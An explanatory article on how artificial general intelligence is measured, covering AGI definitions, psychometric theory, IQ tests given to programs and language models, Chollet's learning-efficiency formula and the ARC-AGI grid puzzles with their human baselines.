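# Benchmarks for artificial general intelligence: IQ-style tests and broad capability batteries

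## What a test of general intelligence has to measure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with the breadth and level of human mental ability. Researchers disagree about how to define this precisely, and they have built two main kinds of test for it. An IQ-style test uses novel problems of one type, on the assumption that success on them indicates general ability. The best known is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. A capability battery combines many tests meant to cover the full range of abilities that general intelligence requires. One battery produces the AGI Score, a percentage totaled across ten mental abilities.

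The disagreement has practical effects. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI was here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how new technologies might upset the military balance. He meant machines at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to reason with general knowledge and to take a person's place in nearly any industrial or military operation. They did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

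AI researchers did not notice the paper for years and arrived at the same phrase independently. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* dates this to "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues including Legg (2026), gives 2001. Goertzel liked the echo of "general intelligence" in psychology, the quality that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He was less happy with the word "general", because any real system will be better at some problems than at others.

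Goertzel and Pennachin's book defined artificial general intelligence as systems that solve complex problems in a variety of contexts and learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created. This definition emphasized learning, whereas Gubrud's emphasized replacing people at work, and the two ideas have never fully merged.

### Three definitions and the tests they lead to

One current definition of AGI, close to Chollet's, is a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person can. A test based on this definition has to present unfamiliar tasks and record how much help and practice the system needed, because a high score after extensive practice would be little evidence of efficient learning.

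*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. A test based on this definition has to cover the full range of these abilities, including ordinary ones such as remembering last week's conversation. The definition leaves out physical abilities and specialised professional know-how, and the paper distinguishes its subject, human-level AI, from "economy-level AI".

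OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in terms of economic work. Wu (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, divides the definition into three conditions: the system must cover most economically valuable work, outperform people at it, and operate with a high degree of autonomy. Testing for these conditions means sampling real jobs and comparing the system's results with those of people who do them for a living.

A system could meet one of these definitions and fail another. A model trained on every tax return ever filed might do an accountant's work superbly but be very bad at learning a new card game. A very quick learner that had never heard of income tax couldn't do the accountant's work until it had studied tax. No educated adult comes close to OpenAI's standard, because nobody can do most jobs. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) adds another definition, which it attributes to Anthropic, based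 on how much AI speeds up scientific research.

A test of general intelligence also has to specify how well a system must perform. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, separates how general a system is from how well it performs. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. The first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were clumsy, but people could ask them about almost anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google concludes that AGI arrived with those early models. Most of the tests, however, require human-level performance as well as breadth.

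### Tasks, skills and abilities

A task is a particular piece of work with a recognisable result, such as winning one game of chess. A skill is reliable competence at one kind of task, such as playing chess well against any opponent. An ability is a capacity that many skills draw on, including skills a person has not yet learned. Examples of abilities are holding several possibilities in mind and spotting the rule behind a pattern.

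Skill at a task is fair evidence of broader ability in a person, but not in a machine. People have to learn chess, so a strong player must have had the abilities needed to learn it, and a teacher can reasonably expect that player to cope with other difficult subjects. Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but its engineers had built in its ability to play chess, and it could not have played draughts or read a newspaper. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists it among systems that outperform all people in one domain without being generally intelligent.

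A tester of general intelligence has to infer abilities, which nobody can observe directly, from performance on tasks. Psychologists have worked on how to do this for more than a century.

### How psychologists infer abilities from scores

Psychologists who study intelligence rely mainly on correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. The English psychologist Charles Spearman explained the reasoning in *General Intelligence* (1904) with a stock market example. If one person's wealth rises and falls with another's, the two may own shares in the same company. Likewise, test scores that rise and fall together suggest that the tests have something in common, even if nobody yet knows what it is.

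In one experiment, Spearman measured how finely 24 schoolchildren could tell apart weights, lights and sounds, and collected gradings of their intelligence from three people. The nine resulting correlations were all positive and averaged 0.38. Measurement errors tend to weaken a correlation, so he corrected for them, and for age and musical training, and got about 0.58. He admitted that the corrections were rough because he had to assume the size of several errors.

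His figures for school performance make the next step easier to see. They cover classics, French, English, mathematics, pitch discrimination and music. Every pair correlates positively, from 0.40 for pitch and music to 0.83 for classics and French. Now suppose that a single common factor lies behind all six, and give each measure a "loading", a number for how strongly it depends on that factor. If nothing else connects the measures, the correlation between any two of them should equal the product of their loadings:

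correlation(classics, French) = 0.958 × 0.882 ≈ 0.84

The observed figure is 0.83. In this way, six loadings reproduce all fifteen correlations to within about 0.06. The common factor, called the general factor or g, typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people on a mental test.

A good fit does not prove that a single mental ability is responsible. Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed that the same pattern can arise without a general factor if each test draws on many small independent processes and any two tests share some of them. Larger data sets also required more than one factor, because certain tests correlated more closely with each other than g could explain.

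Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, proposed two broad factors. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge. In a typical test of it, the test-taker picks the missing shape that completes a grid. Crystallised intelligence is acquired knowledge and skill, which a vocabulary test measures well. Cattell's student John Horn added more broad factors, and John Carroll's large 1993 reanalysis of test data pointed to a similar set.

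The combined result is Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which arranges mental abilities in three levels. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* puts g at the top, about eight broad abilities in the middle (including fluid reasoning, working memory and visual processing), and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as deduction, at the bottom.

Horn and Carroll agreed less than the theory's single name suggests. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recalls that a test author brokered the name in 1999 because two intelligence tests in preparation needed a common label. Horn thought g was a statistical abstraction with no counterpart in the brain. Carroll thought it might reflect something biological, though he allowed that it could be a "mathematical artifact". Critics have also called the evidence for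 the theory circular, because psychologists designed certain tests from the theory and then used the results to confirm it. McGrew, who helped to develop some of those tests, considers this complaint out of date. He cites an analysis of six test batteries and more than 3,900 people that supported the theory's classification of 65 of 66 tests.

That is respectable evidence about people, but the theory derives every factor from differences between people. The mathematics does not guarantee that AI systems' scores will correlate in the same way, and Deep Blue's scores certainly would not have.

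### When a score can be trusted

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. A mathematics test in difficult English has little construct validity if pupils fail because they cannot read the questions. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) distinguished tests that sample the thing the tester cares about from tests whose scores stand for a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. A typing test for an employer of typists is of the first kind, and the tester mainly has to show that the sample is fair. With the second kind, the tester must show that the intended quality, and not some other, accounts for the scores.

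No single experiment can establish that a test measures intelligence. Early users of Alfred Binet's intelligence scale for children valued it because its results tended to agree with teachers' opinions. Half a century later, Cronbach and Meehl observed that a psychologist whose test gave a child an IQ of 135 would believe the test over three teachers who called the child stupid. By then, the scale's results had proved consistent with a great deal of other evidence. Tests of AGI are nearer the beginning of this process, and there is not yet an accepted outside judgement of a system's general intelligence to check their scores against.

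A score means little without a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks. A score of 65 per cent is impressive if adults average 50 but poor if they average 95. The baseline depends on who takes the test, and specialists would set a much higher one than a representative sample of adults. Burnell and colleagues propose using a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work under the same instructions and with the same tools as the AI system.

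Test items, or close copies of them, may also appear in a system's training data, a problem called contamination. A model that has been trained on the published solution to a puzzle can produce the answer without solving anything. The usual defence is a held-out test set, whose items the testers keep secret, but Burnell and colleagues warn that many of the good existing benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) are fully public. Some contamination is tolerable in a history quiz, because knowing the answers is a large part of what it measures, but it defeats the purpose of a puzzle that is supposed to be new to the test-taker.

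Finally, tests become saturated over time, meaning that systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. According to Wu, GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model behind the claims of September 2026, scored 97.6 per cent on the very hard mathematics problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, which leaves less than three points to distinguish a better system.

### One ability or many

If the items in an IQ-style test require very little knowledge and only one kind of reasoning, there are few ways to explain a high score, and the designers can keep writing new items of the same type and keep them secret. But using such a test to measure general intelligence requires a large assumption, that this one ability is representative of the others. A century of correlations gives this assumption some support for people, but researchers have to establish it afresh for AI systems.

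A capability battery doesn't rely on one ability to represent all the others, but its result depends on which abilities its designers include. The batteries from Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues both draw on research on human cognition, and each has ten categories, but the categories differ. Hendrycks's group includes speed. Burnell's group omits it, partly because speed depends on hardware and networks, and includes metacognition, a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, which is not one of Hendrycks's categories. A fast system with poor insight into its own mistakes would therefore do better on Hendrycks's battery than on Burnell's.

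Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, think that testers should give up both the search for an underlying intelligence and the fixed list of tasks. They imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who decides in advance that handball and badminton are what count gets a robot that fails at polo. The engineer who looks for a general "athletic intelligence" finds that no single quality can serve three sports with conflicting demands. The engineer who trains across all three sports succeeds. Dhar and her co-authors would therefore score a system M by its average performance over a whole environment of tasks, which for a finite set comes to

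E(M) = Σ Q(t) × f(M, t)

where f(M, t) is the system's success on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q(t) is the weight of that task. They would also record how success falls off as tasks get harder, because two systems with the same average may fail in quite different places.

The formula removes the hidden trait but still needs Q, and in the thought experiment someone still has to write the list of sports. The experiment favors the winning engineer over the others, because the winner had polo in the environment from the start, unlike the engineer who settled on two sports.

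## Giving machines IQ tests made for people

Testers can give machines a test that psychologists have already tried out on thousands of people, rather than write new tasks. Researchers have done this since the 1960s, and in July 2026 a language model reached an IQ of 136, higher than 99 per cent of people. How much that result means depends on how IQ scores are calculated.

### How right answers become an IQ

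The British psychologist John Raven published his Progressive Matrices in 1938, and many puzzle-style IQ tests still follow their format. Each item is a grid of figures, often three by three, with the bottom-right figure missing. The test-taker picks the missing one from six or eight options. In an easy item, every row might contain a circle, a square and a triangle, with the number of dots inside them rising from one to three across the row. If the last row begins with a triangle holding one dot and a circle holding two, the answer is a square holding three. Harder items combine more rules. The puzzles use no words, and *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) counts them among the tests that psychologists developed in the hope that they would be fair to people from different cultures.

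Other IQ tests are more varied. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which a psychologist gives in person, includes vocabulary questions, mental arithmetic and strings of digits to repeat, as well as visual puzzles.

In an IQ test, the human baseline is part of the score itself. Early IQs were ratios of "mental age" to actual age, so a child of 12 who performed like a typical child of 10 had an IQ of 10/12 × 100, or 83. The ratio makes no sense for adults, since a typical 50-year-old does not solve more puzzles than a typical 25-year-old. Publishers of modern tests therefore "norm" them. They give the test to a large sample of people chosen to resemble the population, and then compare each new test-taker with people of the same age in that sample:

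IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − average score) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the sample's scores spread around the average. Suppose people average 22 right answers on a 36-item test, with a standard deviation of 6. Someone who gets 31 right is 9 answers above average, or 1.5 standard deviations, and has an IQ of 100 + 15 × 1.5 = 122.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 93 per cent of people do worse.

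An IQ score shows how a person ranks relative to other people, so someone with an IQ of 120 is not 20 per cent more intelligent than average. The scale is less reliable towards the top because few people score that high. Only about one person in 740 reaches 145, so a sample of 2,000 people would contain two or three.

### Programs that took the tests

Thomas Evans, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote a program called ANALOGY in the 1960s to answer questions of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these?" It took a coded description of the lines and curves in each figure and worked out which shapes were inside, above or beside others. It then described the change that turned A into B and chose the option that required the most similar change to C. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, Bringsjord and Schimanski describe ANALOGY as the largest program of its time in Lisp,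 a programming language popular with AI researchers.

In 2003, Bringsjord and Schimanski wanted to revive this line of work under the name "psychometric AI". They proposed defining the field of AI as the attempt to build things that score well on intelligence tests. They expected readers to find this definition absurdly narrow, and replied that some of the tests are much richer than most people suppose.

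The same year, Sanghi and Dowe (2003) published a result that was awkward for that proposal. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* describes a student project of about 960 lines of Perl code that took a quarter of a semester. The program searched each question for keywords such as "next" and "sequence" to guess its type, then applied a fixed procedure for that type. For a number series, it checked whether the numbers rose by a constant amount, grew by a constant factor, or followed one of a few other standard patterns. For a word puzzle such as "wi..nt", where two letters must finish one word and start another, it tried entries from a word list until one fitted. For example, "de" gives "wide" and "dent".

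The program averaged 96 over twelve IQ tests, close to the human average of 100, but Sanghi and Dowe had retyped most of the questions into a form it could handle. They also gave it the score expected from guessing on questions it could not process, such as those with pictures. Despite this score, nobody would call the program intelligent, and it failed if the wording of a question changed slightly.

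The program scored 112.5 on one test and only 59 on another. Before giving the results, Sanghi and Dowe had remarked that a very high score on one IQ test and a very low one on another would be abnormal. The program did well where the questions were mostly about numbers and patterns, and badly where they needed general knowledge or an understanding of language, so its score on one test was a poor guide to its score on the other.

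### Why Dowe and Hernández-Orallo thought the tests were not for machines

In 2011, after IBM's Watson computer won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman offered to assemble a new set of intelligence tests for it and give it a real IQ. He doubted anyone would accept soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that this had in effect already happened with the student program, and that the program's success was evidence against the tests.

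Detterman could have chosen questions that the program would fail, but he would have had to choose new ones whenever someone improved the program. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compared this to CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. A CAPTCHA separates people from current machines, and its designers replace it once machines can solve it, but it isn't generally considered a measure of intelligence.

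Their deeper objection was to the norming. An IQ compares a person with other people, and there is no corresponding population of machines. Engineers can build a program to behave in almost any way, so an "average machine" is meaningless. Testers therefore cannot measure an item's difficulty for machines the way they do for people, by counting how many solve it. An engineer could even write a program that fails the easy items and solves the hard ones.

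How well a test item indicates general ability in people is a poor guide to how well it does so in machines. Number series are good indicators of g, the general factor, in people, yet a few lines of code can solve them. Reading distorted letters probably has very little to do with g, but it was hard for computers in 2012.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo preferred to derive difficulty from mathematics. Hernández-Orallo had already tried this in 1998 with the "C-test", a set of series puzzles. Each puzzle's difficulty was roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that could produce the series. People's results on the C-test correlated strongly with their results on IQ tests. But the student program did slightly better on the C-test than people did, so a precise definition of difficulty was not enough to keep a narrow program from passing. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that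 a test for an unknown machine must assume almost nothing about it.

### Shortcuts through a million matrices

Researchers next trained neural networks (programs that learn from examples) on matrix puzzles generated by computer. *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018), by David Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind, introduced more than a million of these puzzles, called Procedurally Generated Matrices or PGM. Each puzzle had eight options, so guessing would get 12.5 per cent right. Their best network got 62.6 per cent when the test puzzles resembled the ones it had trained on. When they trained it only on the lower half of the range of sizes and shades and tested it on the upper half, it got 17.2 per cent. A person who has understood that the shapes get darker along the row would have little trouble applying that rule to new shades.

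RAVEN, a set of 70,000 puzzles that Chi Zhang and colleagues released in 2019, had a worse fault. Sheng Hu and colleagues showed in 2021 that a network could pick the right answer about 72 per cent of the time when it saw only the eight options and not the puzzle grid. People who saw the whole puzzle averaged 84 per cent.

The wrong options revealed the right answer because the generator made each one by changing a single feature of it. If the right answer was a large black square, the wrong ones might be a small black square, a large white square and a large black circle. Most of these options are large, most are black and most are squares, so the option that matches the majority on every feature is the right one. When Hu's group built the options in a more balanced way, the accuracy of the network that could not see the grid fell to about 12 per cent, no better than guessing.

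Both networks counted features because that was easier than working out the rule, and training rewards any method that produces right answers. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests given to language models, warns that the models' high scores on reasoning tests often come from similar shortcuts.

### What language models score

In the first attempts to give language models a matrix test, the models could barely interpret the images. *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024) describes an attempt to separate this problem from poor reasoning. The tester took the 35 matrix puzzles that the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, publishes online, and described each in enough detail for a clever blind person to draw it. ChatGPT-4, which had done too badly on the pictures to get a score, averaged 13 right answers with the descriptions, equivalent to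 an IQ of 85.

That number should be interpreted with care, because random guessing also produces an IQ score. With six options per question, a random guesser gets about 5.8 of the 35 questions right, about 7.2 fewer than ChatGPT-4. At three IQ points per question, the guesser's IQ is 63.5. Mensa Norway doesn't give scores below 85, so the tester had to extend the scale downwards.

Scores then rose quickly, and Tracking AI, a website that tests models regularly, began using a second set of puzzles that it keeps offline. In 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public test but 116 on the offline one. Among people, a score of 136 is in the top 1 per cent and 116 is in the top 15 per cent. The obvious possible cause of the gap is contamination, since the Mensa puzzles are on the internet, although the two tests may also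 differ in difficulty.

By July 2026, a model had matched o3's public-test score on the secret puzzles. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reports 136 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the first model above 130 on that test, and 130 for Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable. GPT-5.6 did equally well when it took the test with vision, whereas in June 2025 all ten of the leading models in Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) were text-only. On the public test, Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) put the top score at 145 in April 2026, which is so high that there are few people to compare it with.

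The Wechsler scale gives a fuller picture, though of older models. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, turned its questions into text and image prompts for six models from 2024, and had clinical psychologists mark the answers. They left out the tasks that need a hand, such as arranging blocks, and so could not score speed. Three of the models did as follows, on the usual scale with an average of 100:

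| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

Profiles like these are very rare in people. If verbal and perceptual scores correlate at 0.6 among people, which is realistic, the gap between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of 15 × √(2 − 2 × 0.6), or about 13.4 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap of 64 points is nearly five times that, and about one person in a million would have a verbal lead that large. The average of the model's two scores is 113, which would suggest a fairly bright all-rounder but describes neither its verbal nor its perceptual performance.

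*Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) reports a similar split in 18 models, also from the GPT-4 period. The best had an estimated IQ of about 125 on text and 103 on pictures. No model solved more than 20 per cent of the missing-number puzzles, although number series had been a strength of the student program in 2003. The three conversation styles of Microsoft's Bing Chat ran on the same model with different hidden instructions, but got different IQs.

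Newer models have closed much of the gap. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote harder tests and gave them to successive versions of Google's Gemini. On a puzzle about balancing scales, the oldest version, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved 46 per cent of the items in words and 31 per cent in pictures, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97 per cent of both. Spotting what is missing from a picture improved more slowly, from 53 to 80 per cent. The researchers call this kind of visual skill "largely stagnant", which seems too harsh given their figures. These percentages are not IQs, because no sample of people took the new tests.

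### Why a machine's IQ does not carry over

The main objection to all these scores does not depend on how high or how uneven they are. It runs as follows:

1. A person's IQ is informative because people who do well on the test tend to do well on many other mental tasks.
2. Psychologists learned this by testing people, and it need not be true of anything else.
3. To read a machine's score in the same way, a tester would have to show that the items draw on the same ability in machines, and that this ability goes together with others in machines as well.
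4. The published IQs of language models come without that evidence.
5. A machine's IQ therefore does not support the predictions that a person's IQ supports.

Psychologists have a name for part of what the third step demands. A test has measurement invariance if test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of a right answer, whichever group they belong to:

P(right answer | ability, group) = P(right answer | ability)

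A vocabulary question about cricket fails this condition for English and American test-takers, since the English will do better even if both groups have equally large vocabularies. The Wechsler memory tasks fail it much more badly for machines. A person hears a string of digits once and has to remember it, but a language model that receives the digits as text can still read them when it answers, so its working memory score of 150 is for a different task.

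Invariance is not enough, because the ability must also predict other abilities. Dhar and colleagues found some reason to doubt that it does. They compared models' performance on abstract puzzles with their standing on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that people often did not prefer the better puzzle-solver. This is only weak evidence, because popularity is a rough measure of usefulness. The more even scores of recent models do not settle the matter either, because developers may have improved vision and reasoning separately.

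Defenders of the tests can accept all of this and still find them useful. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, for instance, think it unwarranted to assume that abilities are organised alike in brains and models, but they use the tests to track how particular abilities improve. A model that solves new matrix puzzles from pictures can find rules in pictures of that kind, whatever else it can or cannot do. This conclusion does not depend on comparing the model with a population of machines or on its score correlating with anything else. But the test items must be secret, the options must not give away the answer, and the model should interpret the pictures itself. GPT-5.6's result on the offline test is therefore better evidence than ChatGPT-4's, because in 2024 a person had described every picture in words for ChatGPT-4.

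On this reply, the puzzles are still useful but the IQ score is unnecessary, since "solved 80 per cent of these matrices" would express the finding just as well. The reply also leaves open whether a system solved the puzzles by reasoning afresh or after practising on thousands of similar ones. François Chollet tried to address this problem with ARC-AGI, in which each puzzle has its own rule and the test-taker must construct the answer.

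## Chollet's definition of intelligence and the grid puzzles built on it

Chollet set out his definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* in 2019, while he was a researcher at Google. The paper contains a formula for how efficiently a system learns and a set of puzzles meant to put the idea into practice.

### Why skill alone is poor evidence

As Deep Blue showed, developers can raise a system's skill at a fixed task without making it any better at learning. They can build the skill in, as IBM's engineers did, or supply practice, for example by having a program play millions of games against itself. *ARC-AGI Series*, an introduction to the puzzles by ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs them, says developers can "buy" skill in these ways.

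A high score may therefore reflect the developers' intelligence more than the system's. To judge the system itself, a tester has to account for what it was given. Chollet divides this into priors (what the system knows about a task before it starts) and experience (the relevant new information it receives while learning).

The tester also has to consider how far the test goes beyond the training. A pupil who has memorised the answers to twenty sums can pass a test of those same sums. Chollet uses the term "generalisation difficulty" for the gap between what the training reveals and what the test requires.

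Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the tasks' generalisation difficulty. The tasks should be new to the developers as well as to the system. Otherwise, the system could handle a situation it had never met by following instructions a programmer had written for exactly that situation.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. The doubt seems reasonable. A mathematician who takes twenty years to master a subject and then transforms it has not learned efficiently, but few people would call her unintelligent. A benchmark can still rely on the weaker claim that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, provided that nobody treats its score as a measure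 of intelligence as a whole.

### The formula

Chollet's formal measure is below, with the paper's subscripts written in brackets and omitting a superscript that repeats the required level of skill.

```
I(IS, scope) = Avg[T ∈ scope]  ω(T) · θ(T) · Σ[C ∈ Cur(T)]  P(C) · GD(IS,T,C) / ( P(IS,T) + E(IS,T,C) )
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I(IS, scope) | The intelligence of the system IS over a chosen range of tasks, the scope |
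| Avg[T ∈ scope] | The average over every task T in that range |
| θ(T) | The level of skill at the task that the tester counts as sufficient |
| ω(T) | The value the tester puts on the task, which also brings different tasks onto one scale |
| C and Cur(T) | C is a curriculum, one possible course of training. Cur(T) is the set of all those that bring the system up to the required skill |
| Σ and P(C) | The sum over those curricula, each weighted by its probability P(C) |
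| GD(IS,T,C) | Generalisation difficulty |
| P(IS,T) | The system's priors for the task |
| E(IS,T,C) | The system's experience during the curriculum |

The last three quantities depend on the length of the shortest computer program that performs the task at the required level. Suppose this program is 1,000 bits long. If the system already contains 400 bits of it before training, its priors are 0.4. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program still missing once you have the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. It is close to 0 when the training reveals the whole solution and close to 1 when it reveals almost nothing. Experience is the relevant new information in the training, again divided by 1,000. If the system fails to absorb some of this information, that information counts again the next time it is shown.

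Suppose two learners both reach a skill of 0.9 at this task, each with priors of 0.4 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. For simplicity, the task's value is 1 and each learner has only one possible curriculum. The first learner sees 3 examples, each containing 200 bits of new information, so its experience is 600/1,000, or 0.6. The second sees 300,000 examples and absorbs them so slowly that each still gives it one new bit on average, so its experience is 300,000/1,000, or 300.

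First learner: 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.45

Second learner: 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.4 + 300) ≈ 0.0015

By the formula, the first learner is 300 times as intelligent as the second, although an ordinary test of skill would give them equal marks. The formula counts information rather than examples, and the first learner's examples each contained more of it, so the ratio is smaller than the 100,000-fold difference in the number of examples. In practice the gap would probably be wider, since 300,000 examples are likely to cover most of what the test requires, which lowers the second learner's generalisation difficulty.

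Nobody can work out these numbers for a real system. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest program for every task, so generalisation difficulty, priors and experience cannot be computed exactly. A tester would also have to list every course of training that might succeed, estimate how likely each one was, and use judgement to set the value of each task. An ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 score is the percentage of puzzles solved and includes none of these quantities.

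Chollet used the formula to guide his puzzle design. If all test-takers start with the same knowledge and see the same few examples, the formula's denominator is the same for everyone. If the puzzles are also hard to prepare for, the share a test-taker solves should show how efficiently it learns.

### From the formula to coloured grids

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 set, shows a few pairs of grids. In every pair, a hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Puzzles usually have three example pairs, according to ARC Prize, though some have as many as ten. Grids can be up to 30 cells on each side, and each cell has one of ten colours.

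The test-taker has to construct the answer, including the size of the grid, and a single wrong cell makes it wrong. There are no answer options, so a neural network can't solve the puzzles by comparing them, as one did with RAVEN's matrix puzzles. Lucky guesses are also very unlikely, because even a three-by-three grid can be filled with ten colours in a billion ways.

To keep priors equal, the puzzles assume only core knowledge, the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's term for basic notions that children typically have before the age of four. Children this young know that objects hold together and continue to exist when hidden, and that some things pursue goals. They can also count small numbers of things and recognise simple spatial relations, such as symmetry or being inside something. The puzzles require no language and no facts about the world. ARC Prize argues that a test in English would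 disadvantage people who don't know English and AI systems not trained on large amounts of English text.

The rest of the design is meant to stop test-takers from preparing. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the puzzles that determine official scores are secret. The original collection had 400 training puzzles, 400 harder public ones for evaluation and 100 private ones. The organisers added 100 "semi-private" puzzles in 2024 for testing commercial models. These are less secure because testers have to send them to the companies that run the models.

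### One puzzle from start to finish

The first puzzle in the public training set, 007bbfb7, has five example pairs. Here is one of them, with Y for yellow cells and dots for black cells. The lines in the output are only there to make it easier to read.

```
Input:      Output:

Y . Y       Y . Y | . . . | Y . Y
. . .       . . . | . . . | . . .
. Y .       . Y . | . . . | . Y .
            ------+-------+------
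            . . . | . . . | . . .
            . . . | . . . | . . .
            . . . | . . . | . . .
            ------+-------+------
            . . . | Y . Y | . . .
            . . . | . . . | . . .
            . . . | . Y . | . . .
```

Santilli, a programmer who has published notes on the puzzle, narrows down the rule in stages. The output is three times as wide and three times as tall as the input, so it may help to divide it into nine blocks the size of the input. Each block is either entirely black or an exact copy of the input, and the remaining step is to work out which blocks get a copy.

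A second example shows that the positions of the copies depend on the input. From the first pair alone, a test-taker might guess that the copies always go in the top corners and the bottom middle. The second input has seven orange cells, with black only in the top left and bottom left corners, and its output has seven copies, with black blocks in the same two positions. A block contains a copy if the corresponding input cell is coloured, and is black if that cell is black.

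The test input has orange cells (O) in six positions, so the answer needs six copies:

```
Input:      Answer:

O . O       O . O | . . . | O . O
O . O       O . O | . . . | O . O
O O .       O O . | . . . | O O .
            ------+-------+------
            O . O | . . . | O . O
            O . O | . . . | O . O
            O O . | . . . | O O .
            ------+-------+------
            O . O | O . O | . . .
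            O . O | O . O | . . .
            O O . | O O . | . . .
```

The solution uses only the ideas of copying a shape and of position within a larger whole. A person who has never seen the puzzle can find the rule from two or three examples, but the rule helps little with the next puzzle.

### How well people do on ARC-AGI-1

For years, the official human baseline for the private puzzles came from only two people. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), they scored 97 and 98 per cent and solved every puzzle between them. Their results show that the puzzles are solvable, but give very little indication of how an average adult would do.

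In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) provided a much better estimate. They recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and gave most of them five public puzzles, with up to three attempts at each. About ten people tried each puzzle. On average they solved 76.2 per cent of the training puzzles and 64.2 per cent of the harder evaluation puzzles. On the evaluation puzzles, a third of the participants solved everything they tried and a sixth solved nothing.

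Of the 800 puzzles, 790 were solved by at least one person in a group of about ten. The averages are less certain, because a quarter of the people in the evaluation group dropped out before finishing. Counting every puzzle they skipped as failed gives an evaluation average of 55.9 per cent, and counting them all as solved gives 68.9 per cent.

AI systems get two attempts at each puzzle, so the fair human figure to compare them with is the 60.2 per cent of evaluation puzzles that LeGris's participants had solved after two attempts. In its announcement of ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) lists a slightly higher human average, 64.2 per cent, in a table whose scores are all supposed to be for two attempts.

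### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

By then the designers had found several weaknesses in the original puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes them. The most serious was that many of the puzzles could be solved by brute force. A program could try huge numbers of combinations of simple operations, such as rotating, cropping or recolouring, until one fitted all the examples. Entrants to a 2020 competition, mostly using methods of this kind, had between them solved 49 per cent of the private puzzles.

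Repeated use had also made the private puzzles less secret. Four competitions had used the same 100 puzzles, and the organisers had given entrants about 10,000 scores on them. An entrant who changes a program and sees its score rise learns a little about the hidden puzzles, and these hints add up over thousands of scores. The public and private sets also differed in difficulty, so a score on the public puzzles was an unreliable guide to a score on the private ones.

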